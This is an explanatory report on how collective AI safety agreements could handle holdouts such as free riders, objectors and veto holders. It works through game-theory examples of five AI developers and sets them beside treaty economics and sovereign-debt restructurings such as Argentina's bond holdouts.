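# How collective AI safety agreements should treat parties who refuse to join or can veto them

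## Holdouts and the four ways to treat them

In a collective AI safety agreement, several AI developers or states accept limits on how they build AI, on the understanding that the others will too. The agreement may be a treaty, a code of practice that companies sign, or a plain promise between rivals. The limits can range from outside testing before a release to a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A holdout is a party that refuses to join an agreement the others want, whatever its reason.

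Many collective agreements survive a few holdouts. If four out of five factories stop polluting a river, the river still ends up much cleaner. AI may be different because the danger may depend on the most capable system, which a single developer can build. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms. Each firm chooses how fast to advance while safety research moves forward at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits, so a firm that slows down runs the same risk as one that races.

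Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, describe their own position in similar terms. In September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a three-step plan for slowing AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei committed the company to one step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and wrote that the other two need coordination across the industry and between governments. The leading labs could in theory slow down at any time, as Huamani and Chan (2026) noted for the Associated Press in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, but competition keeps them from doing so. When Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks that November, Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart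 and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On those figures, a developer that paused alone for a year would probably lose its place at the frontier to a competitor.

### Free riders, objectors and veto holders

A free rider would gain from the agreement, but gains more if the others carry it out without its taking part. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, counts this among the main obstacles to safety measures that everybody would welcome, because each company has a reason to leave the safety spending to the rest. An objector would be worse off under the agreement than with no agreement. Examples are a company whose only product is one the agreement bans, and a state that expects the limits to keep it in second place permanently.

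A veto holder is a party whose refusal stops the agreement for everyone. The rule for adopting the agreement determines which parties hold a veto, regardless of their payoffs. A veto holder can therefore also be an objector, or it can want the agreement badly and refuse only to see what the others will offer.

Economists use the word "holdout" more narrowly, and in different ways. Miceli (2009), writing about land, uses it for the owner of a plot that a large project cannot proceed without, which this report calls a veto holder. He proposes forced sale as the remedy for holdouts and a tax as the remedy for free riding. *A General Theory of Holdouts* (Yu 2025), which covers takeovers and corporate debt, traces the holdout problem to the incentive to free-ride on other people's participation. An argument about holdouts in one of these literatures may therefore not apply to what the other calls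 a holdout.

These refusals all look alike from outside. An honest objector says the terms would burden it too much. That is also the best thing for a free rider to say, because a party that passes for an objector may get an exemption or a payment. A veto holder can say it to demand more in return for its consent. Property law has long faced this problem. When a government takes land by eminent domain, its power to buy without the owner's consent, it pays the market price, although owners often value their land at more. *Bargaining for Takings Compensation* (Bell and Parchomovsky, 2005) explains that courts do not just ask owners what their land is worth to them because nobody else can observe or verify that value.

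How much a developer would lose by slowing down is probably even harder to check, because it depends on the developer's private forecasts of its revenue and its rivals' progress, and on how dangerous it thinks its own models are. Even a lab that sincerely thinks the danger is small, and so counts as an objector by its own estimate, would be a free rider by everyone else's.

### The four rules

Compulsion binds a holdout without its consent, by vote, law or force. This is ordinary within a country, where statutes apply to companies that never agreed to them, and some developers now ask for such a statute. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines principles for AI legislation, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports his view that only law can secure wide compliance.

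Compulsion is much harder between states. The economist Scott Barrett starts from the fact that joining a treaty is voluntary. His *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) stresses that no third party can enforce an environmental treaty, so the members' own incentives have to hold it together. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as reproduced by the intergovernmental legal body AALCO, makes a treaty void if it was procured by an unlawful threat or use of force. States can therefore be bound against their will mostly by votes held under rules they accepted beforehand.

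Buyout means giving a holdout money or access in return for joining or giving up its right to refuse. Exclusion means denying it trade, technology or other benefits that members keep for themselves. The two can look much the same in practice. For example, a policy of supplying advanced chips only to states that sign could be described as either. The difference lies in what the holdout had before. If it could already buy the chips, the policy takes that access away, and the holdout may end up worse off than if nobody had proposed an agreement.

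The last rule leaves parties free, and it has two versions. Freedom to refuse lets the others go ahead without the holdout, while freedom to block lets the holdout stop everyone from going ahead.

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a classic article on property and accident law, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) distinguish three ways for the law to protect something a person is entitled to. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must pay a price that the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it by paying a price set by a court or other public body. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell it even to a willing buyer. Buyout protects the right to refuse with a property rule. Compulsion with compensation protects it with a liability rule, and compulsion without compensation treats the holdout as never having had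 the right.

### Five developers

Suppose each of five developers would lose 5 by slowing down, but each one that slows gives every developer, itself included, a benefit of 2. If *n* of them slow, each of those insiders nets 2*n* − 5, and each outsider nets 2*n*. When all five slow, each nets 5. If one stays out, it nets 8 and the others net 3 each. With three inside, insiders net 1 each and outsiders 6. With two inside, the insiders lose 1 each and would do better to abandon the agreement.

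Whatever the others do, a developer loses 5 by slowing and gains back 2 from its own restraint, so it is always 3 better off staying out. If each developer decides alone, none slows and each nets 0. This is a prisoners' dilemma, which Barrett (1999) uses to model treaties of this kind in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*.

**Freedom to refuse.** An agreement with four insiders netting 3 each doesn't last, because any of them can leave and get 6 instead. Membership settles at three if everyone looks one move ahead. If one of the three quit, the other two would be losing and would quit too, so the first to leave would fall from 1 to 0. The five parties therefore gain 15 in total, out of a possible 25, and the two outsiders get 12 of that 15. Participation thresholds, which set a minimum number of members before an agreement takes effect, build on the same arithmetic.

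**Exclusion.** A penalty above 3 brings in the fifth developer, and if it applies to all five, it also keeps the others from leaving. A threat that works does no harm, because nobody has to carry it out. But it is hard to make credible, because cutting off a trading partner usually hurts both sides. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest where it would gain the most, because those cases need large penalties, which are often not credible. Another approach is to reduce the 3 that a developer gains by staying out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two blocs in an AI race and compares agreements by how much the first defector would raise its chance of winning. If a head start is worth less, a smaller penalty is enough to deter defection.

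**Buyout.** A payment above 3 also brings in the fifth developer. The other four gain 2 each when it joins, so together they would pay up to 8. But if they pay 4, the late joiner nets 9 and the others net 4 each, which gives developers a good reason to join late. Any of the payers can also still leave and save 3 plus its share of the payment. Barrett finds that when an agreement has to be self-enforcing, compensating payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation it can sustain.

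**Freedom to block.** If the other four developers need the fifth's consent and have no fallback, the fifth can demand up to 20, their whole gain. If they have the right to go ahead without it, the most they would pay drops to 8. The demand for 20 is partly a bluff, because a veto holder that blocks the deal gets 0 instead of the 5 it would have had by signing. Contingent offers, which lapse for everyone if any party refuses, are meant to exploit that weakness. Several vetoes are worse than one, because every holder can make the same demand. Kominers and Weyl (2010), in *Concordance among Holdouts*, conclude that when a buyer needs the property of many sellers, fully respecting each one's rights eventually eliminates all trade.

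**Compulsion.** If a vote binds the fifth developer, the developer nets 5. That is less than the 8 it hoped to get by free riding, but more than the 0 it would get with no agreement.

### When the holdout is an objector

Now suppose slowing down costs the fifth developer 12 instead of 5. Full agreement gives it benefits of 10, for a net loss of 2. This makes it an objector, and compelling it to join without compensation harms it. The table compares the two kinds of fifth developer, assuming that the other four stay in and that the penalty and the payment are both 4.

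| Treatment of the fifth developer | If slowing costs it 5 | If slowing costs it 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Free to refuse | Stays out and nets 8; the others net 3 each | Stays out and nets 8; the others net 3 each |
| Exclusion that costs an outsider 4 | Joins and nets 5; the others net 5 each | Stays out and nets 4; the others net 3 each, less what the exclusion costs them |
| Buyout at a price of 4 | Joins and nets 9; the others net 4 each | Refuses and nets 8; the others net 3 each |
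| Compulsion without compensation | Nets 5; the others net 5 each | Nets −2; the others net 5 each |
| Free to block, with no fallback for the others | Can demand up to 20 and net 25 | Needs at least 2 to sign; can demand up to 20 and net 18 |

The five developers gain 18 in total if the objector joins and 20 if it stays out. Joining would lower the objector's gain from 8 to −2, a loss of 10, but would bring the others only 8 more, so no payment from them could leave both sides better off. Calabresi and Melamed call a change efficient if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Bringing this developer in fails that test, so the sensible course is to leave it out. If it holds a veto, the alternative is no agreement at all, and the others could pay it just over 2 to accept and still keep almost 18 of their 20.

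In the exclusion row, any penalty between 3 and 10 brings in the free rider and leaves the objector outside, so their responses show which is which without anyone inspecting their accounts. But it also penalizes the objector for an efficient refusal. Barrett holds that sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, and that payments towards a poorer country's costs can help make the threat fair.

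Compulsion can waste value as well as harm objectors. In *An experimental study of the benefits and burdens of eminent domain*, Winn and McCarter (2018) had people in a laboratory bargain over plots of land that a buyer wanted to assemble. When the buyer faced no competition and could not force a sale, participants lost an average of 18.8% of the available surplus, much of it because buyers offered too little. When the buyer could force a sale, they lost 19.4%. People spent money to influence the official price, and buyers took land from owners who valued it more. This is only one set of experiments, and AI companies are not landowners, but the results are evidence against the assumption that removing the right to refuse eliminates the waste.

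### Where the example stops working

The least realistic assumption is that all developers benefit equally. Because each gains the same 2, a cost above 10 makes a developer object and also makes its membership wasteful. In reality, an objector's membership may still be worthwhile. For example, a developer with the ordinary cost of 5 might gain nothing from the others' restraint, perhaps because it does not believe in the danger. It would lose 5 by joining, while the other four would gain 8 in total, so any payment between 5 and 8 would leave everybody better off. Buyout is plainly the right way to treat this kind of objector, because letting it stay out forgoes a net gain of 3.

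The example also assumes that everyone knows everyone's costs and sees immediately who has slowed down. If members catch a cheat only half the time, a penalty of 4 becomes an expected penalty of 2, which deters nobody. The penalty would have to exceed 6. Fudenberg and Koh also find restraint harder to sustain in a version of their model where rivals see a firm's progress only after a lag, because a longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before anyone can respond. AI companies create such a lag when they use models internally before releasing them.

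The assumption that matters most for AI is that harm adds up smoothly, so that four of five developers slowing down gives four-fifths of the benefit. But one reckless superintelligence project might cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. Suppose each developer gains 10 if all five slow and nothing if even one does not. A lone outsider then nets 0, instead of the 8 it netted when harm added up smoothly, and the four that slowed lose 5 each. Nobody can free-ride any more, and a developer that expects the others to slow does best to slow as well. Fudenberg and Koh get a related result. When the hazard is low, only racing is an equilibrium, in a middle range both racing and pacing are, and when it is high, only pacing is.

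This result is more encouraging than the smooth version's, but it depends on the firms knowing how large the hazard is and agreeing on it. Every developer in this harsher version holds a veto, whatever the agreement's rules on consent. A developer that honestly puts the danger at a tenth of the others' estimate will expect to gain 1 and lose 5 by stopping, so it will carry on, and the other four will gain nothing from having stopped.

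## Why agreements that need everyone's consent fail

In theory, a contingent offer combined with a unanimity rule prevents free riding. The five developers could write an agreement that takes effect only if all five sign. Every signature is then decisive, so a developer that refuses has nothing to free-ride on. It nets 0 instead of the 8 it would get as a lone outsider, while signing brings it 5, so it signs.

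*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) proves that threatening to punish refusal can secure agreement in a wide range of bargains, including takeovers, debt workouts and public goods. In the model, one party, the principal, makes offers to several others, the agents, and each agent's payoff depends on what the others agree to. If the principal can publicly commit to any scheme, its best plan is to offer the outcome with the largest combined gain and threaten any lone refuser with the harshest available punishment. That means canceling the deal for everyone if the refuser would benefit from the others' participation, or going ahead with all the others if their participation would hurt it.

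The principal also keeps nearly all of the gain. An agent whose only alternative is no deal will accept barely more than it would get without one, so an outsider able to make this offer to the five developers could charge each of them almost 5 to sign.

Segal himself doubts that the scheme suits large groups. He supposes that each agent has a small chance of being unable to respond, perhaps because its message gets lost in the mail, and that the principal treats silence as refusal. If that chance is 5%, all five developers respond 77% of the time, but 100 parties all respond only 0.6% of the time. A principal that cancels whenever anyone is missing would almost never complete a deal with 100 parties. It has to proceed without some of them, so a single refusal no longer cancels the deal. This is a serious problem for a treaty among nearly 200 states but a minor one for a pact among a handful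 of frontier developers.

### The threat to cancel

Small groups also rarely use unanimity to prevent holdouts. According to Yu, deals prone to holdouts almost never require it outside land assembly, because the proposer cannot commit to its own threat.

Yu's model has a proposer and several agents who hold claims, such as debt or shares, on an asset such as a company. The asset becomes more valuable as more agents swap their old claims for new ones, and each agent decides separately whether to swap. In one example, three creditors are each owed 6. The asset is worth 9, plus 1 for every creditor that accepts. With no deal, each creditor gets 3. If all three accept, the asset is worth 12, enough to give each creditor 4. But if only two accept, the third can claim its full 6 out of 11, which leaves at most 2.5 for each of the others. Every creditor therefore wants to be the one that refuses,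 and a simple cash offer fails.

A proposer that can commit does far better. It offers each creditor one cent if everybody accepts, but if anybody refuses, the creditors that accepted get claims of 6 that rank ahead of the refuser's. Two of these claims use up the whole 11, so a lone refuser gets nothing. All three creditors accept, and the proposer keeps almost all of the 12.

Yu then lets the proposer replace its offer after a refusal, which it will do whenever carrying out the threat would cost it money. A threat is therefore credible only if the refuser bears the whole cost of the punishment. If the proposer would share that cost whichever agent it punished, no conditional offer does better than plain cash. For example, if a shareholder owns a tenth of a company and a bidder owns the rest, giving $10 of the company's value to other people costs the shareholder $1 and the bidder $9, so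 the bidder won't do it. A creditor of a bankrupt firm is easier to threaten because the firm's owners would get nothing anyway. Yu uses this difference to explain why takeover bidders mostly pay in cash or their own shares, while firms in distress often offer cooperating lenders higher priority for repayment.

Cancelling an AI agreement does badly on this test. If one of the five developers refuses, the other four net 0 each by cancelling and 3 each by going ahead. The refuser can work this out, so it expects them to go ahead and leave it with a net 8. Even if a second developer then leaves, outsiders net 6 each, which is still more than the 5 they would net by signing.

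The threat to cancel the agreement is probably weaker in a treaty than in Yu's model, where a single proposer makes it, because the remaining treaty members have to carry it out together. After a cancellation, any three of the four could revive the agreement and net 1 each.

Making the threat slightly more believable doesn't always help either. In another of Yu's examples, with three equal shareholders, the proposer nets 5 if it can renegotiate at no cost and 8 if it can commit fully. If renegotiating would cost it an eighth of what it would otherwise gain, it nets about 4.94, and it only gets back to 5 when the cost reaches a quarter. The extra commitment also improves the proposer's position in any later renegotiation, which makes renegotiating more tempting. The loss is tiny here, but a vow never to reopen the talks may achieve nothing if it is only half believed.

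Two things could make the threat credible again. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* discusses the first, computer systems that could show one another their inner workings and make conditional promises. The second is the harsher kind of danger, where a single outsider cancels the benefit of everyone else's restraint. The remaining four would then stop holding back whether or not the agreement required it, so a unanimity rule is credible, and it also spares them from slowing down in vain.

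### The smallest group that holds together

When benefits add up smoothly, the same reasoning shows how large an agreement can get without outside enforcement. Let *b* be the benefit that each developer's slowing gives to every developer, and *c* the cost of slowing, with *c* larger than *b*. In a group of *k*, each member nets *kb* − *c*. The group holds together if its members gain, but would lose or break even after one departure, because then anyone who leaves brings the whole thing down:

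(*k* − 1)*b* − *c* ≤ 0 < *kb* − *c*

So *k* is the smallest whole number for which *kb* exceeds *c*. For the five developers, with *b* = 2 and *c* = 5, *k* is three, the number of members the agreement settled at before.

This condition does not depend on the total number of developers, so if there were 100 on the same terms, the lasting group would still have three members. The total gain is proportional to the number that slow down, so those three would achieve 3% of the gain from full agreement, compared with 60% when there are five developers.

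The size of the benefit matters a great deal, though. The table keeps five developers and a cost of 5.

| Benefit to every developer when one slows | Smallest lasting group | Total gain with that group | Total gain if all five slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 30 | 75 |

Everyone joins only in the top row, where there is little to gain. In the bottom row, two developers do so well without the other three that those three can stay out, and the group forgoes 45. Barrett's 1994 article on environmental treaties reached the same conclusion with a more detailed model, in which countries choose how far to cut pollution. A self-enforcing treaty can keep many signatories only when full cooperation would achieve little more than countries achieve alone.

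Letting members choose how much to contribute and how to divide the cost does not remove the problem. In *Contributing or Free-Riding?*, Furusawa and Konishi find that their model of public goods always has groups that can withstand free riding, but these groups usually fall short of the efficient outcome.

This is awkward for people who think advanced AI is very dangerous. If the danger falls steadily with each lab that slows down, the gains from cooperation are large, but few labs will join a voluntary agreement. If one lab can undo everything, an agreement will last only if every lab joins. So the prospects of a voluntary agreement depend partly on a technical question: how much safer the world gets when most labs hold back and one does not.

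### What a participation threshold changes

One purpose of a participation threshold is to protect developers that sign early. A developer that slows down alone loses 3, and two that slow down together lose 1 each. With a threshold of three, no developer has to slow down until three have signed, so one that signs early loses nothing if too few others follow.

The threshold can also be set higher than three. If the agreement takes effect only when four developers sign, each of the four is decisive and nets 3. If all five must sign, as under the unanimity rule, each nets 5.

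But members can waive a threshold. Suppose the threshold is five and only four have signed by the deadline. The four would waive it, because they would net 3 each by going ahead. Three signatories would also waive it, to net 1 each, but two would not, because they would lose 1 each. In general, members want to waive the threshold once there are enough of them to form the smallest lasting group. A threshold above that size changes what anybody does only if something makes it difficult to waive.

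If changing the entry clause requires the refuser's consent, the others can go ahead without the refuser only by negotiating a new treaty. In the example, they won't do that if each would lose more than 3 by starting again, and years of diplomacy could easily cause a loss that large. Four companies that only need to issue a new joint statement don't face this obstacle.

A low threshold has a different drawback, which is that it encourages developers to hold out. With a threshold of three, outsiders do so much better than signatories that all five developers want one of the two places outside, and the way to get one is to refuse early and convincingly. Once two have refused, the other three can sign and net 1, or refuse and get 0. Even developers that expect to sign therefore have a reason to sound reluctant at first. A threshold of five removes this incentive as long as everyone believes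 it will hold, because no place outside is worth having, but it also lets a single objector block the agreement.

### Staying away from the table

Economists often assume that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient deal. According to the Coase theorem, they will capture all the possible gains if making and enforcing agreements costs nothing. *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 1997) objects that earlier treatments assumed too much about who takes part. If participation is really voluntary, each party first decides on its own whether to join, and only those who join then bargain. In the paper's simple model of a public good, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and very small transaction costs are enough to eliminate the efficient equilibrium.

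The five developers can play a game with the same two stages. First, each decides separately whether to attend the talks. Then those who attend make the best deal they can among themselves, so they slow down if there are at least three of them. If everyone expects the same three to attend, those three do, and each nets 1. But nothing in the situation determines which three. Suppose all five attend with the same probability. They are indifferent between attending and staying away when that probability is about 31%. At least three then attend only 18% of the time, and the expected total gain is 2.8 out of a possible 25.

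Suppose attending also costs each developer 0.1 for staff time and lawyers, a fiftieth of what each would net from full agreement. If all five attend with the same probability, the expected advantage of attending over staying away, before this cost, is never more than 0.072. The only remaining outcome in which all five behave alike is therefore that nobody attends. Three developers who knew they would be the ones attending would still net 0.9 each, so the damage comes from uncertainty about who will attend.

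Reserving the benefits for members does not always solve the problem. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, study club goods, which members can withhold from outsiders. Even with clear property rights and no transaction costs, they find cases where the only equilibrium is inefficient, because some parties do better by staying out while the club provides the good and negotiating for access later. A developer could similarly leave its rivals to fund joint safety research and then ask for a licence, which the rivals would have a strong incentive to sell.

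Dixit and Olson end by outlining a form of coercion that restores efficiency. Their argument therefore supports some form of compulsion, even when everyone would benefit from the agreement.

### When only the parties know their costs

The discussion so far assumes that everyone knows everyone else's costs. Segal relates his result about unreliable responses to work on public goods by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite (1990). They assume that each person's valuation is private and that nobody can be forced to accept a loss. Under these assumptions, the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even when the project is almost certainly worthwhile.

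Suppose, in a variation on the five-developer example, that slowing down helps only if all five do it, and that each then gains 10. Each developer has an 80% chance of facing a cost of 5 and a 20% chance of facing a cost of 12, and only that developer knows which it faces. The average cost is 6.4, so the agreement is usually well worth having. But a developer with the high cost would lose 2, so it will refuse any offer that does not compensate it. If the offer includes no payments, all five developers accept 33% of the time. With ten developers, all would accept 11% of the time, and with twenty, 1%.

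Payments make agreement more likely in a small group. Any of the five developers can claim to have the high cost. If exactly one does, the other four pay it a total of 2. If two or more do, there is no agreement. A low-cost developer that tells the truth pays at most 0.5 and expects a net gain of 3.9. If it lies, it might receive the 2, but another developer might also claim the high cost and prevent agreement, so it expects only 2.9. Low-cost developers therefore do better by telling the truth, and the chance of agreement rises from 33% to 74%.

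The scheme still relies on a threat that the parties would regret carrying out. When two developers truthfully claim the high cost, full agreement would be worth 11 in total, so all the parties would be tempted to reopen the talks. If they are known to reopen talks, a false claim becomes safer and more developers will make one.

Even a firm rule stops working in a large group. One more claim among a hundred barely affects whether the deal goes ahead, so low-cost parties make one too. Meeting every claim would mean paying 2 to every party, and no one would be left to fund the payments. This problem is less severe for an agreement among frontier developers, who are few, than for a treaty open to every state.

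### How large a majority to require

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) treats the choice of voting rule as a trade-off. If a few people can decide for everyone, they can make decisions that harm the rest. Requiring a larger majority reduces this harm, and requiring unanimity eliminates it. But reaching a decision takes more time and effort as the required majority grows, and the increase is steep near unanimity because each person whose consent is still missing can demand more in return for it. The best rule minimizes the total of the harm and the effort, and it usually requires less than unanimity.

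The table quantifies the trade-off when benefits again add up smoothly and each of the five developers has a 10% chance of being the objector whose cost is 12. It assumes that the parties never waive a threshold and that no more join than the threshold requires.

| Rule | Chance of agreement | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Three must join; only members are bound | 99% | 14.9 |
| Four must join; only members are bound | 92% | 18.4 |
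| All five must join | 59% | 14.8 |
| Four votes bind all five | 92% | 20.7 |
| Three votes bind all five | 99% | 21.5 |

An agreement that needs all five developers to join does slightly worse than one that needs only three, because it fails so often. Among the rules that don't bind outsiders, requiring four developers works best. A binding vote does better still, because it also brings in the free riders. Before the developers know which of them will object, all five should prefer the binding vote that needs three votes to pass.

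That ranking depends on how much an outvoted developer loses. The objector in the example loses 2, but if it lost more than about 16, requiring all five votes would beat the three-vote rule. A company could well lose that much if the agreement banned its only product, so a majority rule that makes sense for testing standards may be a bad way to decide on a ban.

The table also leaves out inefficiency in the bargaining itself, so it makes unanimity look better than it is. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, model talks in which players can declare beforehand that they will reject anything below a chosen minimum, and each declaration binds with some probability. Under unanimity, an inefficient equilibrium always exists. Efficient ones exist only when the declarations are likely enough to bind and there are few enough players. A unanimity rule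 that would prevent agreement at a conference of states might therefore work for a few companies, but even they could still end up with an inefficient outcome.

Strong bargaining power can also hurt the parties that hold it. *Collective Hold-Up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2022) models a buyer that negotiates with the members of a group one at a time. When the buyer is willing to pay a lot, giving the members more bargaining power causes delay and leaves them worse off, even though nobody has private information. If these losses are large enough, the members would rather give up much of that power. Veto holders in an AI agreement could have the same reason to accept majority voting, if they all give up their vetoes together.

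### Unequal, repeated and hostile dealings

Real developers differ in size. Suppose that when the largest of the five slows down, everyone gains 4, and when any of the other four does, everyone gains 1.5. Under full agreement, each developer still gains 10 and loses 5 by slowing down. But two kinds of group now last, so the number of members no longer determines whether a group will last. One kind consists of the large developer and one small one, which net 0.5 each. The other consists of the four small developers, which net 1 each while the large one stays outside and nets 6. The free-rider problem therefore remains, and the largest developer can free-ride on the group of four even though it is indispensable to the group of two.

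Segal's proof that a threat solves the problem if the parties believe it doesn't require the parties to be equal. But his result that individual refusals stop mattering assumes many small, identical parties, so we can't infer much from it about an industry where each leading firm makes a visible difference. Yu finds that in debt deals, small creditors are harder to punish than large ones. A small creditor would often be paid in full from what is left after a failed deal, and the proposer has to pay for any punishment.

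Repeated dealings help if the parties carry out their threats. Suppose the five developers renew their agreement every month and abandon it for good after any defection. A defector nets 8 instead of 5 in the month it defects, then loses 5 in every later month. Full agreement holds as long as each developer values next month's payoff at least three-eighths as much as this month's. But abandoning the agreement for good is another form of the threat to cancel. If three of the others carry on without the defector, it nets 6 a month instead of 5, so it gains by leaving. Repetition also fails to deter a developer that expects one defection to win the race outright, because the others could no longer respond.

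Direct punishment has to pass Yu's test even though it does not depend on cancelling anything. Suppose the four members can impose a penalty of 4 on the outsider, which would lower each member's own payoff by 1. If the threat works, the fifth developer joins and they never have to impose the penalty. If it refuses anyway, each member nets 2 with the penalty and 3 without it, so they will want to drop it unless they expect the outsider to give in soon. Bringing it in would raise each member's payoff to 5, which may justify a few months of losses. The outsider therefore does best to look as though it will never give in. Measures that hurt the members little, or even bring in revenue, like the tariffs on outsiders in William Nordhaus's proposed climate club, are therefore more believable than measures that hurt both sides equally.

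## Debt restructurings and mass settlements: outvoting or paying the last refusers

When a company cannot pay its debts, a bankruptcy court can impose one settlement on all its creditors, but no court can do this for a country. In 2002 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) proposed a bankruptcy process for states, but too few of its members backed the plan, according to *The International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt Involving Private-Sector Creditors* (IMF, 2020). A government that cannot pay its debts therefore has to ask its creditors to swap their bonds for new ones that are worth less, and each creditor would rather let the others take the loss.

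### Argentina and the funds that refused

Argentina defaulted on at least $81 billion of debt in 2001. According to *Settling Sovereign Debt's "Trial of the Century"* (Cruces and Samples, 2016), the debt consisted of 150 bonds governed by the laws of eight jurisdictions and held by more than half a million people and firms. In 2005 the government offered a swap that cost creditors about 73% of the value of their claims, roughly twice the average loss in such deals. Holders of 76% of the debt accepted. A second offer in 2010 raised the total to about 93%, leaving bonds with a face value of $6 billion unexchanged.

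Some of the refusers were individual Italian investors, who hired the law firm Duane Morris to recover their money. Others were hedge funds that had bought the bonds for a small fraction of their face value. One of these funds, Elliott Management's NML Capital, led the lawsuits. Funds like NML benefited from the 93% who accepted, because their losses left Argentina better able to pay the refusers in full.

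For years the lawsuits brought in nothing, because it is very hard to seize a foreign state's property. The funds then turned to a clause in which Argentina had promised to rank the old bonds equally with its other debts. A federal court in New York found that Argentina had broken this promise by paying only the creditors who had accepted the swap, and by passing a law against paying the holdouts. It ordered Argentina to pay the funds their whole claim whenever it paid the other creditors what was due. If $100 million of interest fell due on the new bonds and the funds' claims came to $1 billion, Argentina had to pay both or neither. The order also covered the banks that handled the payments, because the court expected Argentina to disobey. After the order took effect in June 2014, Argentina's payments no longer reached the creditors who had accepted the swap, and it defaulted again, this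 time on them.

The court order in effect turned free riders into veto holders. Argentina's law against paying holdouts was a public commitment never to reward refusal, but that commitment lasted only until voters chose a new president in November 2015. In *MCHA Holdings, LLC v. The Republic of Argentina* (S.D.N.Y., 2016), the court agreed to lift its order if Argentina repealed the law and paid every holdout that had reached a deal by the end of February. By then some holdouts were obstructing others that had agreed to settle, and the court found that keeping the order in force would be unfair to those who had agreed, according to the ruling as quoted in Steptoe's *Judge Griesa Conditionally Lifts Injunctions to Facilitate Settlement of Argentina Bond Litigation*.

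Four funds, including NML, settled for $4.65 billion. Elliott made roughly 10 to 15 times its original investment after legal costs, according to a Wall Street Journal estimate cited by MercoPress (2016). Much of the growth in the holdouts' claims came from interest. New York law adds 9% a year to overdue interest payments, a rate set in 1981, when inflation was about as high. On the seven bonds with the most holdouts, claims grew from $1.7 billion to between $4.3 billion and $7 billion. Cruces and Samples estimate that the 2005 swap was worth about half as much as the claim of a holdout that had won its judgment in 2008. Refusing was therefore very profitable for creditors who could afford a decade of litigation. Argentina was still settling with the last holdouts in July 2026, according to a news report republished by Duane Morris.

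### Letting a majority bind the rest

A collective action clause is a term in a bond contract that lets a large majority of the holders change the payment terms for all of them. The government that issued the bonds proposes new terms, usually a swap into new bonds, and holders vote in proportion to the face value they own. If enough vote yes, the new terms also bind holders who voted no or never replied, so a lost letter is much less likely to block the deal than if everyone had to consent.

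Governments issue bonds in batches called series, and the clauses differ in how they pool the votes. Suppose a government owes $10 billion, including one series worth $200 million. The table shows the majorities usually required under the newest clauses and how much a fund would have to own to keep that small series out of the deal.

| How the votes are counted | Majority needed | Holding that blocks the change |
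|---|---|---|
| Each series separately | 75% of the series | Just over $50 million of the small series |
| Pooled, with a second test in each series | Two-thirds of all the series together, and half of each one | About $100 million of the small series |
| Pooled only | 75% of all the series together | Just over $2.5 billion |

Blocking a restructuring costs about fifty times as much under full pooling as under separate votes. To use the pooled vote, the government must offer all the pooled holders the same new bond, or the same choice of bonds.

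These clauses became widespread in New York bonds only from 2003, too late for most of the bonds on which Argentina had defaulted. In 2020 Argentina and Ecuador used the newer kind for the first time, with the two-test method. Argentina swapped $66 billion of bonds and Ecuador $17.4 billion, according to Newbery's *Restructuring*. In Ecuador, holders of more than 98% accepted and the vote bound the rest. In Argentina, holders of 93.5% accepted and the vote raised the share exchanged to 99%, according to The Japan Times (2021). Two series fell short of the required majority.

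Argentina therefore won over almost the same share of its creditors in 2020 as in its two earlier offers combined. But the earlier refusers had blocked payments to everybody else, whereas in 2020 the vote bound most of those who refused. It helped that creditors lost about 36% in 2020, half as much as in 2005. The vote probably also raised the share who accepted, 93.5%, because Argentina and Ecuador both treated outvoted creditors worse than those who accepted. Creditors who held out got no compensation for deferred interest. Ecuador extended their old bonds to 2040, when the last of the new bonds come due. Argentina gave some of them the new bonds with the worst repayment dates and no right to share in any better offer later. These penalties cost the governments nothing to impose, which meets Yu's condition for a believable threat.

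The IMF counts nine restructurings between 2014 and 2020. They took 1.2 years on average, compared with 3.5 years for earlier ones, and no private creditor sued after a government used the voting clauses. Not all of this is due to voting, because most of these governments also opened talks before they defaulted.

Chung and Papaioannou, in a 2020 study cited by the IMF, found that investors pay more for a bond with a clause that lets others overrule them, presumably because the clause also protects them from other people's refusals. Once a default is near, however, a bond whose holders can block a deal becomes attractive. During Ecuador's talks, the one bond that required 75% of its own holders to agree traded above the rest.

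### How to win a vote with 60%

Two of Argentina's tactics alarmed its creditors. The first was to reserve the right to decide after the vote which bond series to count together. The second, nicknamed Pac-Man, was to return later to any holders the first vote had not bound and pool them with creditors who had already accepted.

Together these tactics could defeat the point of requiring 75%. Suppose holders of $6 billion accept and holders of $4 billion refuse. The government could offer the first group slightly better terms and pool it with refusers who hold $2 billion. The yes votes would then be $6 billion out of $8 billion, exactly 75%. The government could repeat this with the remaining refusers and bind everyone with the support of only 60%.

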